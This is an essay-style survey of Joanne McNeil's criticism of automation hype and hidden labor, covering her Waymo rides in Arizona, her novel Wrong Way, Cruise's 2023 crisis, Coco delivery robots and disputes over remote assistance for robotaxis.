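# Joanne McNeil on Automation Hype, Hidden Labor and Driverless Cars

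## McNeil's technology criticism before the driverless-car novel, to 2022

Joanne McNeil is an American technology critic and novelist. She wrote *Lurking* (2020), a history of the internet from its users' perspective, and *Wrong Way* (2023), a novel about a "driverless" car with a driver hidden inside. McNeil argues that products sold as automated often depend on workers the seller hides, and that talk of automation makes it hard to see who does the work and who bears the risk. She developed this argument through film columns, book reviews and an office job she hated.

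McNeil grew up in Brockton, a working-class city south of Boston. In a 2023 interview with the Los Angeles Public Library, she said she had spent two decades as a writer, critic, essayist and journalist, mostly covering technology. According to an early biography on Nieman Lab's *Articles by Joanne McNeil*, she ran The Tomorrow Museum, a collection of images and essays on how technology, science and economics were affecting the fine arts. In the fall of 2008, during the recession, she applied to every job on Craigslist and took the one she was offered, at a call center, where she read scripts off a computer screen from ten to six. She later said in Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*, an interview with the writer Claire Evans, that an automated system would have been easier for the company than she was.

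*Lurking* is subtitled *How a Person Became a User*. A lurker reads an online forum without posting, and McNeil is fond of the early web because it let people watch, try out a name and work out who they were among strangers. Platforms that insisted on real names and sold advertising against profiles turned the lurker into a user. The book mostly treats labor as a side topic. In *Our Silicon Valley, Ourselves*, a review of several books about life in the tech industry, Tamara Kneese picks out a passage in which McNeil, then a contractor at an online magazine, had to bring in a set number of page views and lost the job for lack of a following. Kneese also discusses McNeil's account of *Workers Leaving the Googleplex*, a 2011 video by the artist Andrew Norman Wilson about the divisions in Google's workforce. McNeil argues that Google needs its janitors, guards and cafeteria staff and has made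 them largely invisible. Kneese is impatient with this argument. She writes that anyone who has visited a tech campus has seen those workers, and asks for whom the critic is making them visible. Her question is a good one to ask about nearly everything McNeil wrote afterwards, because calling labor "hidden" means little without saying who doesn't see it.

In *Speculations*, a June 2019 column for the quarterly Filmmaker, McNeil had already described computer graphics as a trade where hiding the labor is part of the craft. The artist Alan Warburton told her that the work makes you very aware of labor, because you spend so long hunched over a machine trying to get something to look right. Good work usually looks seamless, so the better it is, the less viewers notice the labor behind it.

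The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" in 2018 for the practice of presenting human work as if a machine had done it. Gig work is paid by the task or short contract, usually without an employee's protections. One example is Amazon Flex, a delivery platform that NELP, an American workers' rights group, compares to Uber. A safety driver is an employee who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car and can take over. In tele-operation, a person steers or moves the vehicle from a distance. In remote assistance, the software keeps driving while a person at a distance responds to its requests for information or suggests a path.

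### Who counts as an expert

In December 2021 McNeil published *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic* in Nieman Lab, criticizing the authority that she thought the press had given too freely to technology critics with ties to the industry. She wrote that ten years earlier, newspapers had treated Silicon Valley as a niche concern, and a reader curious about a new Facebook feature might end up on the blog of someone who had worked on it. With so little coverage elsewhere, people with industry ties became the veteran critics. Some were academics with fellowships funded by Microsoft, and others worked at Google and gave conference talks about Facebook's privacy problems. Newsrooms invested seriously in covering the industry only after Edward Snowden leaked surveillance documents in 2013 and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions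 of Facebook users.

McNeil thought the old deference to industry insiders had continued after the shortage ended. She blamed it for The New York Times's decision in 2019 to publish an op-ed by Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, against breaking up the company. She was nearly as critical of Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021. Haugen's move from whistleblowing to the Aspen Ideas Festival struck McNeil as cynical face-saving. McNeil also recalled the 2013 protests against the private buses that carried Google staff from San Francisco to work. She asked why anyone should now listen to the people who had been inside the buses if they had only recently come to agree with the protesters they ignored. She thought the real experts were the reporters and commentators who had never taken Silicon Valley money.

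In *some old notes on the techlash*, a 2019 essay that an art magazine dropped and she posted in July 2021, McNeil disputed Mark Zuckerberg's account of when the technology industry's reputation soured. Zuckerberg had told Facebook's staff that the whole industry enjoyed glowing press for about a decade, until the mood changed after the 2016 election. McNeil countered with Rebecca MacKinnon's 2012 book on the state-like powers of Facebook and Google, the 2013 article in The Economist that introduced the word "techlash", and the San Francisco activists who smashed a Google bus piñata that same year. If such criticism was already public by 2013, insiders who turned against the industry in 2018 were late to it.

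The obvious reply is that insiders know things outsiders cannot see. Haugen is the best example, because nobody without employee access to Facebook's systems could have copied those documents. More generally, where staff are bound by nondisclosure agreements, the facts come out when somebody inside decides to talk. Insiders also persuade other insiders. Kneese describes how Wendy Liu, a former Google intern and startup founder, came to doubt the industry partly by reading an essay by Anna Wiener, who had worked in customer support at a startup.

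McNeil's two named examples are also too different to group together. Clegg was an executive defending his employer under his own name, so any reader could discount his op-ed, whereas Haugen brought evidence. The test of never having taken Silicon Valley money is too broad, since it would disqualify a contract worker who moderates posts for Facebook, the sort of person McNeil wanted to hear more from eight months later. Her complaint holds up better as one about rank. The press took well-paid people at their word about the industry, while nobody was quoting its janitors and temps.

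That reading also fits what McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library in 2023. She said that people in AI respond to criticism by telling the critic that she doesn't understand the technology. McNeil answered that anyone who does understand it knows its failures, which "always come back to human labor". A system built to do what a person does needs people to produce its training data and to fill in when it goes wrong.

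### Amazon introduces its workers

The column "Meet Your Driver" appeared in April 2021, while McNeil was rewriting *Wrong Way*. It is about a series of short documentary-style films on Amazon's YouTube page that also ran as advertisements on streaming services. In *Speculations*, McNeil begins with Janelle, an employee who compares entering an Amazon warehouse to walking into the Chocolate Factory with a Golden Ticket. Janelle talks about providing for her young son, who loves the packages from "Mommy's work" and appears briefly on screen. Another employee has just had a baby, and another narrates in American Sign Language. The films have titles like "Meet Ricardo" and "Meet Ron, military veteran and Amazon Delivery Service Partner".

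Amazon's videos presented its workers as happy people with good jobs, whom the company was proud to introduce. McNeil saw recruitment material, which she called "creepy" in *2021 writings and miscellany* (2021), a newsletter summing up her year. She countered the videos with fiction, chiefly two films about the kind of work they advertise. Boots Riley's *Sorry to Bother You* follows a telemarketer, a job McNeil had reason to recognize. Ken Loach's *Sorry We Missed You* is about Ricky, a father of two who becomes a parcel courier for a company much like Amazon. He is told, "You don't work for us, you work with us", as quoted in Film Comment's *Short Take*, and in practice he is an independent contractor.

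In answer to Kneese's question, Amazon was hiding nobody, since it put the workers' faces on television. But a viewer would have trouble learning from a title like Ron's who employs whom. A Delivery Service Partner is a separate business that delivers Amazon's packages and hires the drivers. A bipartisan group of US senators complained about this arrangement in January 2024. In their statement, which appears on Vote Smart as *Baldwin Joins Bipartisan Group of Senators in Calling Out Amazon's Mistreatment* (2024), they said that few Americans realize Amazon does not accept the drivers in Amazon vests as its legal employees. Janelle is an employee, Ron is a "partner", and a Flex driver has a third kind of relationship with the company, but the friendly format obscures these differences. McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that people talk about the gig economy almost as if it were separate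 from the rest of working-class labor. She distrusted that habit, though the legal differences do determine who owes a driver sick pay.

The Shift Project (2025), a Harvard research group that surveys hourly workers, later found that delivery workers at Amazon earned $19 an hour, while unionized drivers at UPS earned $35. Much of that gap comes from length of service. UPS drivers start at $21 and approach $40 after ten years, and more than half have been there longer than that. Amazon's start at $17, and their pay doesn't rise with tenure. Nearly half have been in the job for less than a year, and 26 percent had gone hungry in the past month because they couldn't afford enough to eat. These figures suggest that the people in the delivery films were an unusual sample, though they don't prove that Janelle was acting, and she worked in a warehouse, not as a driver.

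Uber and Lyft produced media in this genre before Amazon did. *Driven By Hustle*, an article on that media, describes a film in which a driver named Keith, who hopes to open a dog day care center, says that driving for Uber brings "no stress". Amazon still publishes holiday profiles of its workers, including one of a former teacher who became a Delivery Service Partner and hired many of his old students.

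### A dancer in a robot costume

In August 2021 Elon Musk announced that Tesla was prototyping a humanoid robot, the Tesla Bot. The figure that danced on stage was a person in a costume, but Musk promised that the robot "will be real" and would run on the AI system in Tesla's cars, which he called "semi-sentient robots on wheels".

McNeil opened her October column, "Twilight of the Robots?", with this scene. She wrote that Musk's grand claims were meant to disguise how little autonomous driving the cars could do. The dance looked to her like a desperate bid for some of the nervous excitement that people feel about the machines of Boston Dynamics, a robotics company famous for its videos. On this reading, the promise of a robot helps sell the existing cars, because buyers who believe the car is already half a robot may assume a whole one is only a matter of time and forget to ask what the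 car does today.

Three months before the launch, Krisher and Dazio (2021), in *California opens probe into whether Tesla's 'full self-driving' option is the real deal*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles was reviewing whether Tesla advertised its cars as fully autonomous when they were not. In later filings, quoted in IoT World Today's *Tesla Accused of False Advertising Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Features* (2022), the department said the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" suggested an autonomous vehicle. It said cars with those features could not operate as one, either when the advertisements ran or at the time of the filing. A state administrative judge has since found that Tesla broke the law by misleading consumers, according to QOSHE's *Elon Musk's 'self-driving' delusions get a reality check* (2026).

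McNeil was right about the advertising early on, but she undersold the engineering by calling it "minimal", which was harsh. By 2022 Tesla's cars could steer, brake, change lanes and obey traffic signals by themselves, provided a human watched and stepped in. By her summary, the column's wider theme was that the android's role in film was changing as the shortcomings of AI became visible all around us. That remark was about 2021, and it has dated faster than the part about Tesla.

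The dancer is also a poor example of fauxtomation, because everyone could see the costume. A better example came three years later, at a Tesla event in October 2024 where humanoid robots mixed with the guests and served cocktails. Vora and Atanasoski (2026) recall in *AI's AURA* that within days the press was reporting that people had been controlling the robots remotely. The robots were real this time, as Musk had promised, but the guests couldn't see the people operating them.

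### The content moderators

McNeil set out the labor argument most fully in a book review. Content moderators are the workers who go through posts, images and videos and remove what a platform forbids. In August 2022 she reviewed *We Had to Remove This Post*, a novella about them by the Dutch writer Hanna Bervoets, in The Nation's *What's Life Like for the Content Moderator?*

According to a summary on Just Tech of *Behind the Screen*, Sarah T. Roberts's 2019 study, there are more than 100,000 commercial moderators, and they are "mostly invisible by design". Users see a tidy feed and may assume that software tidied it. McNeil found the company's side in another novel, Sam Byers's *Come Join Our Disease*, where a fictional social media firm boasts that when its moderators do well, nobody knows the work needs doing. She credits a 2014 Wired article by Adrian Chen with first bringing the job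 to wide attention.

By 2022, though, the secret was already public, and McNeil complains that Bervoets's novella does no more than reveal it. The narrator, Kayleigh, works for a subcontractor called Hexa and tells her story to a lawyer. Several of the strangest episodes come from Newton (2019), *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, a report based on interviews with a dozen current and former workers at a contractor in Phoenix, all of whom had signed nondisclosure agreements. In these episodes, managers remove the locks from the lactation room because moderators were having sex there, a man is about to jump from a nearby roof, and colleagues start to believe the conspiracy theories they are paid to screen. Bervoets lists Newton among her sources, and McNeil doesn't accuse her of theft.

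Bervoets left out the financial pressure that keeps moderators in the job. The moderators in Newton's report earned $4 an hour above Arizona's minimum wage and struggled with their bills. Managers timed their bathroom breaks, and anyone whose accuracy score fell below 95 percent risked being fired. Kayleigh, by contrast, owns her late mother's house and politely evicts the tenants. Her debts come from buying an ex-girlfriend a television, a turntable and a trip to Paris, and when she has had enough of Hexa she finds a nice job in a museum. McNeil found this unbelievable, because someone with those options would leave or never apply. Newton's report shocks readers because the people in it can't leave. Without that pressure, what remains is a catalog of horrors, which Josh Sklar, a former Facebook moderator whom McNeil quotes, called "misery porn".

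McNeil therefore wanted to hear from the workers themselves. She praised Rita J. King, whose 2001 cover story for The Village Voice described her time moderating AOL chat rooms from a call center in Albuquerque. McNeil advised asking moderators what they want rather than what they have seen. She guessed that they want health insurance, mental health care, food, housing, child care and better pay. She also wrote that if torturing its workers is an intrinsic part of the system, Facebook has to die, along with TikTok and YouTube.

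Those two conclusions conflict, because a moderator who wants better pay presumably wants the job to go on existing. Sklar did not ask for abolition. Sklar told The New Republic about posting a resignation letter that listed problems with Facebook's moderation and proposed solutions, partly to prove that the people doing the work had insights the company could use. It also matters how much of the harm is "intrinsic". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that moderators employed directly by the platforms in Britain and the United States can generally get good psychological help whenever they need it. TikTok's moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their "wellness breaks" to see the in-house psychologist, and a man who moderated the dating app Grindr from Honduras, also for a contractor, called the support there worthless. Good counseling doesn't make a beheading video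 harmless, but when care varies this much by employer, some of the damage comes from the contract, and a company could fix that without shutting down.

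## Human drivers in "driverless" cars: the Arizona rides and the novel Wrong Way, 2023

On New Year's Day 2023, McNeil was in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, hoping to ride in a car without a driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran a robotaxi service there that let passengers hail cars by app, normally with no human driver on board. McNeil took four rides, and a person drove the car each time. In her January 2 newsletter, *Joanne's day riding Waymo Ones*, she called the cars "extremely un-autonomous".

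It had rained that morning, which is rare in a place that gets about eight inches a year, and McNeil had been hoping for such complications. While it rained, the app showed all cars as busy. Around lunchtime the sky cleared enough for her to book a trip from Whole Foods to Target, and a new alert appeared, "an autonomous specialist is accompanying this ride." Through the glare on the windshield she could make out hands on the steering wheel. The driver sat silent while a recorded voice greeted her by name, then drove the whole way, following map directions on a phone. Neither the app nor the text messages gave his name.

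McNeil asked the drivers what was going on and got three different answers. The first said Waymo was short-staffed over the holiday and hadn't had time to set up the autonomous mode. When she asked about the weather, he said either "no" or "I don't know". The second said the company never gives a reason, but he guessed it was the rain. He added that he usually worked remotely and that if she tried again the next day, there would probably be nobody at the wheel. She got the first driver again on her third ride, which was awkward because he now knew she was spending the holiday riding Waymos around the suburbs. The last driver told her that none of the cars were driving themselves that day, and that whether they would the next day depended on how fast the puddles dried.

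Customer service told McNeil less than the drivers did. When the rain returned and the cars were "busy" again, a representative promised that service would resume in fifteen minutes. McNeil asked whether the weather was the cause. The representative seemed to start typing twice but did not answer.

The alert was accurate in that a specialist was in the car, but "accompanies" suggests someone supervising the software, and this specialist was driving. Two screens behind the front seats still showed the computer's view of the road, with blocks for cars and circles for people, as if the driving depended on it. McNeil found the display "almost convincing" until she noticed that it left out the puddles. Still, she could see the driver, and all three drivers answered her questions. She wrote that Waymo had clearly instructed them to pretend to be invisible, though she inferred this from their silence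 and none of them told her so.

The rides on one wet holiday show that Waymo would sell human-driven rides through an app for autonomous ones without explaining why. Waymo (2019) had described cars that come to a safe stop in bad weather and wait for it to improve, but did not mention employees taking over for the day. McNeil had assumed the company would suspend service. The rides can't show how often people drove, though, and two of the three drivers described the day as an exception. The second driver's usual job slightly supports the company's case, since he could only work remotely if the cars normally ran without him.

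### Rain, snow and Boston

McNeil ended the newsletter by saying she didn't expect to see these cars in Boston "anytime soon", because the city gets 47 inches of rain and 48 inches of snow a year.

The part of that reasoning about rain looks weaker now. On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco while Waymo's cars were carrying passengers. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A rider named Edward Frazer spent an hour and a half trying to cross the city in a car that pulled over about ten times. He couldn't reach customer support, which seems to have improved less than the cars' handling of rain. Waymo then suspended service for the day, and the following Monday it shut down across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News,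 *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Nearly four years after puddles in Chandler had led Waymo to put people back behind the wheel, it took flooded streets to stop the cars, and Waymo suspended service, as McNeil had expected it to do in Chandler.

Waymo's ability to drive in snow is harder to judge. In July 2025 a Waymo product director, David Margines, told Boston officials that the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). Validation here means checking that the software has learned what its engineers tried to teach it. That October, Waymo (2025) said it does this by driving in snowy cities, provoking losses of traction on closed courses, and running simulations after the snow has melted. The weather limited this testing in Denver, where, Westword found, the cars arrived before the hottest,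 driest winter in nearly a century. Waymo still opened driverless rides there in September 2026. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow, more than McNeil's figure for Boston, and The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in it.

Waymo's cars came to Boston in May 2025, a little over two years after the forecast. People were driving them, which would have been familiar to McNeil. The City of Cambridge (2025), across the river, told residents that the cars would not operate in autonomous mode or take passengers. The cars returned in 2026, again with specialists driving at first, according to Boston 25 News' *Waymo planning return to Boston to lay ground work for future service*. Bostonians still can't hail one without a driver, and the immediate obstacle is state law. Waymo (2026) acknowledged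 that Massachusetts would first have to legalize fully autonomous vehicles.

The governor's office had planned to do that in an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in the spring of 2026 after the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, objected (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In October unions rallied again and testified to a legislative committee about lost income and safety (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*). Some officials shared McNeil's worry about winter. City Councilor Ed Flynn cited snow banks, along with double-parking and road construction (CBS News, *Waymo wants Massachusetts to legalize driverless cars*). McNeil was right that the service wouldn't come soon, but the weather was at best half the reason. She overlooked the drivers' opposition,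 which is odd for a critic who writes about hidden labor.

### Teresa, AllOver and the hidden driver

The Chandler rides did not inspire *Wrong Way*, which came out in November 2023. McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that she began the novel in the summer of 2018, finished a poor first draft in the fall of 2019, and cut about a third of it in early 2021. She had invented a driverless car with a driver in it well before Waymo sent her four such cars.

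The novel is set around Boston in 2028. Teresa is 48 and lives with her mother because she can't afford a place of her own. In the first chapter, which the publisher, FSG Originals, posted as *Read the First Chapter*, she swims laps at the Y and remembers her jobs, with the number of each lap standing for her age at the time. At sixteen she sells jewelry in a catalog showroom, earns about forty dollars' commission on each engagement ring, and picks out a garnet ring that she never gets around to buying. At eighteen she reads a telephone sales script in a dark cubicle, much as McNeil did in 2008. She then does data entry in Brockton, McNeil's home town, and spends a summer pouring wine at a country club. Whenever a job requires a four-digit code she uses 7485, which is about the only thing she carries from one employer to the next.

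A recruiter finds her a contract at AllOver, a technology giant that calls itself an "experience company". She rides a shuttle bus from South Station with fifty other trainees, who learn that contractors will steer AllOver's new "driverless" car from a secret compartment while passengers believe it has no driver. McNeil worked out the driver's posture by leaning over a chair in her living room. She imagined the compartment as a mess, with a Post-it note here and some chain mail there, because a company that didn't care wouldn't tidy a space customers couldn't see.

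AllOver calls these drivers "seers". In one training scene they play chess against what look like robotic ducks, which first display their inner workings, as if to show there is no trick. After the game the trainees discover a person behind a pane of fake gears. The scene is modeled on the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine whose exhibitor opened its doors to show the clockwork before each game, while a human player hid inside. Amazon later took the name for its online marketplace for small paid tasks. McNeil told Pioneer Works that Amazon's apparent lack of embarrassment about this interested her, and that she wanted to show how a technology company would deal with that history. AllOver admits that the Turk may have been a fraud, then credits it with inspiring real inventions, including the telephone.

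The chief executive, Falconer Guidry, talks like a socialist. McNeil based him partly on Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, because she thought Dorsey's charisma made people invest in his fantasies. The rest came from imagining an Elon Musk who did everything he does now but posted lines like "every billionaire is a policy failure". She summed up the result as "the same plunder, but different language about it". Guidry is useful to the book because his slogans are about workers, so employees with a grievance find that their boss already agrees with them.

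### Stopgaps, customers and old jobs

AllOver presents its drivers as a stopgap until the software is ready. Claire Evans, who interviewed McNeil for Pioneer Works, said the human in the novel is instead a "placeholder for an ideal that never comes". McNeil agreed, and pointed to the content moderators whom social networks still need. The arrangement looks worse because AllOver's recruiting pitch promises trainees "a backstage pass to a new career", according to RealClearBooks' *The False Promise of Driverless Cars*, while the company tells everyone else the job is temporary.

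"Never" has turned out to be too strong a claim about the person in the driver's seat. The second driver in Chandler had already moved to remote work by 2023, and Waymo now reports hundreds of thousands of commercial rides a week. But the company still sends people to drive in a new city, as it did in Boston, before it lets the software take over. The driving work therefore moves from city to city, which doesn't help a driver who stays behind. The argument is stronger for the people who help the cars remotely, because the companies haven't shown that they can do without them.

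McNeil also thinks some customers like the illusion. She told Pioneer Works that the very rich will keep their chauffeurs as status symbols, but she expects the upper middle class to choose the self-driving car because the sight of working people "reminds them of their own uncertain futures". This is a shrewd motive for characters in a novel, but no evidence supports it as a claim about actual passengers, who may want an empty car for the quiet or out of curiosity. Ellen London, an editor at the Boston broadcaster GBH, is only one customer of the sort McNeil had in mind, but she took a Waymo in Miami because taxis were scarce. In Tziperman Lotan and London's *Car, no driver* (2026), she calls the ride pleasant and almost eerily quiet, and says she missed chatting with the driver.

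The book is more original about the worker's side, because Teresa doesn't mind being hidden. At the jewelry counter her manager posed her like a mannequin and reminded her to smile, and McNeil told the library that Teresa dislikes the emotional labor people expect of women who deal with the public. In the compartment nobody can ask her to smile. In exchange for that privacy she watches strangers all day, and McNeil meant the later scenes to show this changing her in ways she hasn't admitted. Her preference complicates the idea of rescuing hidden workers by making them visible, since she would rather stay where she is if the pay is decent.

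*Wrong Way* uses Teresa's job history to make its third argument, that gig work continues the low-paid work that came before it. Before joining AllOver, she spent three decades in jobs that ended, learning her employers' secrets without having any power over them. The continuity is convincing, though the first chapter also shows that some conditions have worsened. The showroom paid commission and trusted a teenager to count the cash and put it in the safe. "It was a good job", Teresa thinks, but those stores no longer exist.

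Reviewers mostly liked the social observation and disagreed about the story. Publishers Weekly's review, *Wrong Way* (2023), praised the book's "warm beating heart" and found the satire sharper for being set against Teresa's life. The bookseller City Lights quotes Peter C. Baker in The New Yorker, who felt he was watching "a literary sneak attack on the very idea of 'the future'", and lists the novel among the magazine's best books of 2023. Kirkus Reviews' review, also titled *Wrong Way*, was less enthusiastic. It called the book sharply observed and extremely well written but complained that readers wait more than half its length to learn why an intelligent woman is so passive, by which time the story has lost any chance of momentum. McNeil deliberately wrote a heroine with modest goals and a drama about how hard it is "to live an ordinary good life". Kirkus's criticism still holds, since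 a reader can understand why Teresa expects so little and also want something to happen.

### Cruise in autumn 2023

While McNeil was promoting the novel, Cruise, a General Motors company that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, was in crisis. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, injuring her severely. Weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of leaving the dragging out of the video it first supplied and suspended its permit, according to The Star (2024). Cruise then grounded its whole fleet, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, announced on November 20 that he was resigning, according to Fortune (2023). The company pushed out nine other executives and laid off a quarter of its staff.

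In between, on November 3, The New York Times published the report that mattered most for McNeil's argument, *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023). It said Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each car and, citing two people familiar with the operations, that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Half of Cruise's 400 cars had been in San Francisco, so the staffing ratio implies about 300 workers for the cars there.

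Vogt replied on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban settings, as quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. A spokesperson, Tiffany Testo, added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that cars often asked for help before they were certain to need it, according to Gizmodo Australia (2023). Cruise also said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, who gave directions but did not steer, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

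Cruise's figures are consistent with each other. One assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time would be busy for 30 percent of a shift, and one with 20 cars at 4 percent would be busy for 80 percent. The figures could also be consistent with the Times's ratio, if the newspaper counted everyone who kept the fleet running and Cruise counted only the people at the screens at any one time. At an average of 12 miles an hour, a session every four to five miles would mean a request every 20 to 25 minutes, each lasting a minute or less.

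Teresa, by contrast, steers the whole time from her compartment. AllOver's car couldn't move without her, whereas a Cruise car without its assistants would have kept driving until it met something it couldn't handle. McNeil recognized the difference, telling the library that Cruise's remote workers had no "actual fake steering wheel in front of them" but were pressing buttons and troubleshooting. She had gone further in the Pioneer Works interview, before the Times report came out, when she described remote operators who "take control of a car" that gets stuck. Cruise denied that its assistants did this. The risks also differ, because in a crash Teresa would be in the car, while a remote assistant would be at a desk, though possibly distressed.

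"Does that make anyone feel safe? I certainly don't", McNeil said of the interventions, in an interview excerpted in HOLO's *Joanne McNeil Reminds Us Driverless Cars Are Not So Driverless* (2023). How often the cars need help doesn't settle whether they are safe. A car that requests help early may be safer than one that never does, and none of these accounts attributes the dragging to a remote worker. The department complained about the missing footage, which is good evidence that Cruise was not candid with its regulator but is little help in determining who was driving.

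Cruise's account does support McNeil's view that the human workers are more than a stopgap. Vogt wrote that the assistants' share of the driving was already so low that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that human review was useful in some situations. In other words, the company considered its hidden workers cheap enough to keep, and Vogt did not promise that they would disappear as the software improved.

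## Delivery robots and robotaxis in Los Angeles, 2025 to 2026

Coco Robotics delivers restaurant orders in Los Angeles with small wheeled robots and advertises the people who steer them. The company recruits pilots who have played games like Mario Kart. At the end of June 2025, McNeil came across one of the robots outside her apartment in Echo Park and followed it. *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* (New York Review of Architecture, 2025), her longest piece of reporting on such machines, opens with that walk.

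The robot was a pink box that clanked like an old remote-controlled toy. It headed straight for a young woman, who laughed until she realized it wasn't going to turn, then stepped out of the way. A man held out his palms as if bracing for a crash. The robot braked so abruptly that he had to skip to one side, and it set off again once the path was clear. Later it rolled into a tree pit and tried repeatedly to get back onto the pavement while a small crowd watched. McNeil pitied the person somewhere, "maybe Finland, maybe the Philippines", who must have been steering it out.

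In August McNeil described these encounters to Zach Rash, one of Coco's founders, at the company's base in Venice. Coco had just raised $80 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Rash said the robots always yield to pedestrians. They slow down near people and stop before hitting them, which the company calls the "cone of politeness". If the pedestrian doesn't move, the robot will "sit there forever", but it goes once the pedestrian steps aside. By that definition the robots yielded to both people in Echo Park, although both had to get out of the way. McNeil then asked about someone in a wheelchair who needs the whole sidewalk. Rash said the robot would clear out of the way, and where it couldn't, a remote operator would take over, turn it around and find a place where it fits. In that case, how long the person in the wheelchair has to wait depends on how quickly the operator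 responds.

McNeil credits Coco with being unusually open about these workers, but she doesn't report what they earn or quote any of them. That is a pity, since three years earlier she recommended asking content moderators what they want.

Rash argues that the robots replace car trips. They are lighter and slower than cars, use less energy and don't need parking. McNeil had heard this before from Travis VanderZanden, founder of the scooter company Bird, who promised cities an alternative to the car. Bird left scooters all over the sidewalks before it went bankrupt. McNeil and the host Paris Marx take up the comparison in *Silicon Valley Doesn't Know What Makes a Good City*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, where they discuss how delivery robots and robotaxis are promoted with recycled, disproven claims about improving transportation.

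Later figures on robotaxis give the two of them some support. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between fares, but driving nearly half their miles without a rider makes it hard for robotaxis to relieve traffic.

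The Coco robot finally stopped at Echo Park Eats, a complex south of Dodger Stadium where 26 restaurants that exist only on delivery apps share kitchens. The complex belongs to CloudKitchens, a company headed by Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick. Rash had talked about working with local restaurants and relieving strip malls where "twenty drivers" wait for food, and McNeil felt she had found the opposite. One robot's trip isn't enough to establish where most of Coco's orders come from, but the building suits robots well. Lili Romero, who has delivered for Uber Eats, told McNeil that drivers there collect the bags from lockers without talking to anyone. Rash's plan would remove drivers like her from the parking lot, and she thinks "all of our driving days are numbered".

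### Work without the workers

The walk took place in Echo Park, a historically Latino neighborhood where many people were afraid to leave home. Federal agents had raided restaurants and car washes, and immigration arrests that June were triple those of a year earlier. During protests downtown, people had set Waymo cars on fire. Around the same time, Waymo extended its geofence, the mapped boundary within which its cars operate, to include McNeil's neighborhood. She called the machines "a moving symbol of the city being cleansed" of its immigrants and working class.

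McNeil offers little evidence of a causal link, though a symbol doesn't need one. Her closest evidence is a remark by Romero, who grew up in the farming city of Salinas. Romero said that agricultural companies had been quiet about the raids because they assumed they could automate the work. That is plausible, but it is a driver's opinion about an industry McNeil didn't investigate.

Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008) depicts workers in Tijuana who operate robots across a fortified border, picking oranges, driving cabs and minding children. One character says the United States gets "all the work without the workers". Rivera told McNeil that the film now appears in startup pitch decks, and that one chief executive had cited it as an inspiration for employing people in poorer countries to run robots in richer ones. Rivera had not foreseen that companies would also record the operators'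 work to train their replacements.

McNeil calls the robots and robotaxis "quarantine technology", a product of the pandemic that lets people who work from home avoid strangers who earn less. As evidence, she notes that Coco began in 2020 and says Waymo launched its robotaxi service the same year. The Waymo date is right only for driverless rides, which the company opened to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020. It had been selling rides there since December 2018, mostly with safety drivers on board. The pandemic may have made driverless rides more attractive, but Google had started the project that became Waymo in 2009.

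### What Waymo denied

Waymo is much bigger now than when McNeil wrote. In February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American cities. In September it provided about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard. Herger (*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate of more than 900 cars in Los Angeles and 1,200 around San Francisco. Reporters disagree about how many places Waymo serves. In the same week of November, Aguilar Prieto (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026) counted 13 operating areas and Potter (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) counted 15 metropolitan areas.

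The essay's most serious charge is that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, misdescribed how the company's cars work. Mawakana told the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that "we do not do tele-operations", that Waymo does no remote driving, and that "it is all onboard software systems". McNeil wrote that a filing with California's utilities regulator contradicts this. Waymo did not respond to her request for comment.

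Waymo asked in *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) to carry paying passengers in San José and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. McNeil quotes from it that workers "are able to remotely move" the cars. The quote comes from a footnote about Event Response agents, where Waymo wrote that they can do this in very limited circumstances, such as moving a car from a freeway lane to the shoulder, at very low speed and over a very short distance. McNeil calls these agents tele-operators and says they can move a car when the software fails, which makes an emergency measure sound routine.

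In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote workers. The trucking company Aurora (2026) replied that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely. But Waymo's letter said that a specially trained agent in the United States could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it off a fast road. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

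Waymo can move its cars from a distance, which is tele-operation even at walking pace. If the company has never used this capability, as it says, Mawakana's first two statements are accurate, though she could have mentioned it. Her third statement, that it is all onboard, is inaccurate even if the car does the driving. The filing that McNeil read describes a Remote Assistance team that gives the cars "information and suggestions" on request and can help one route around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn.

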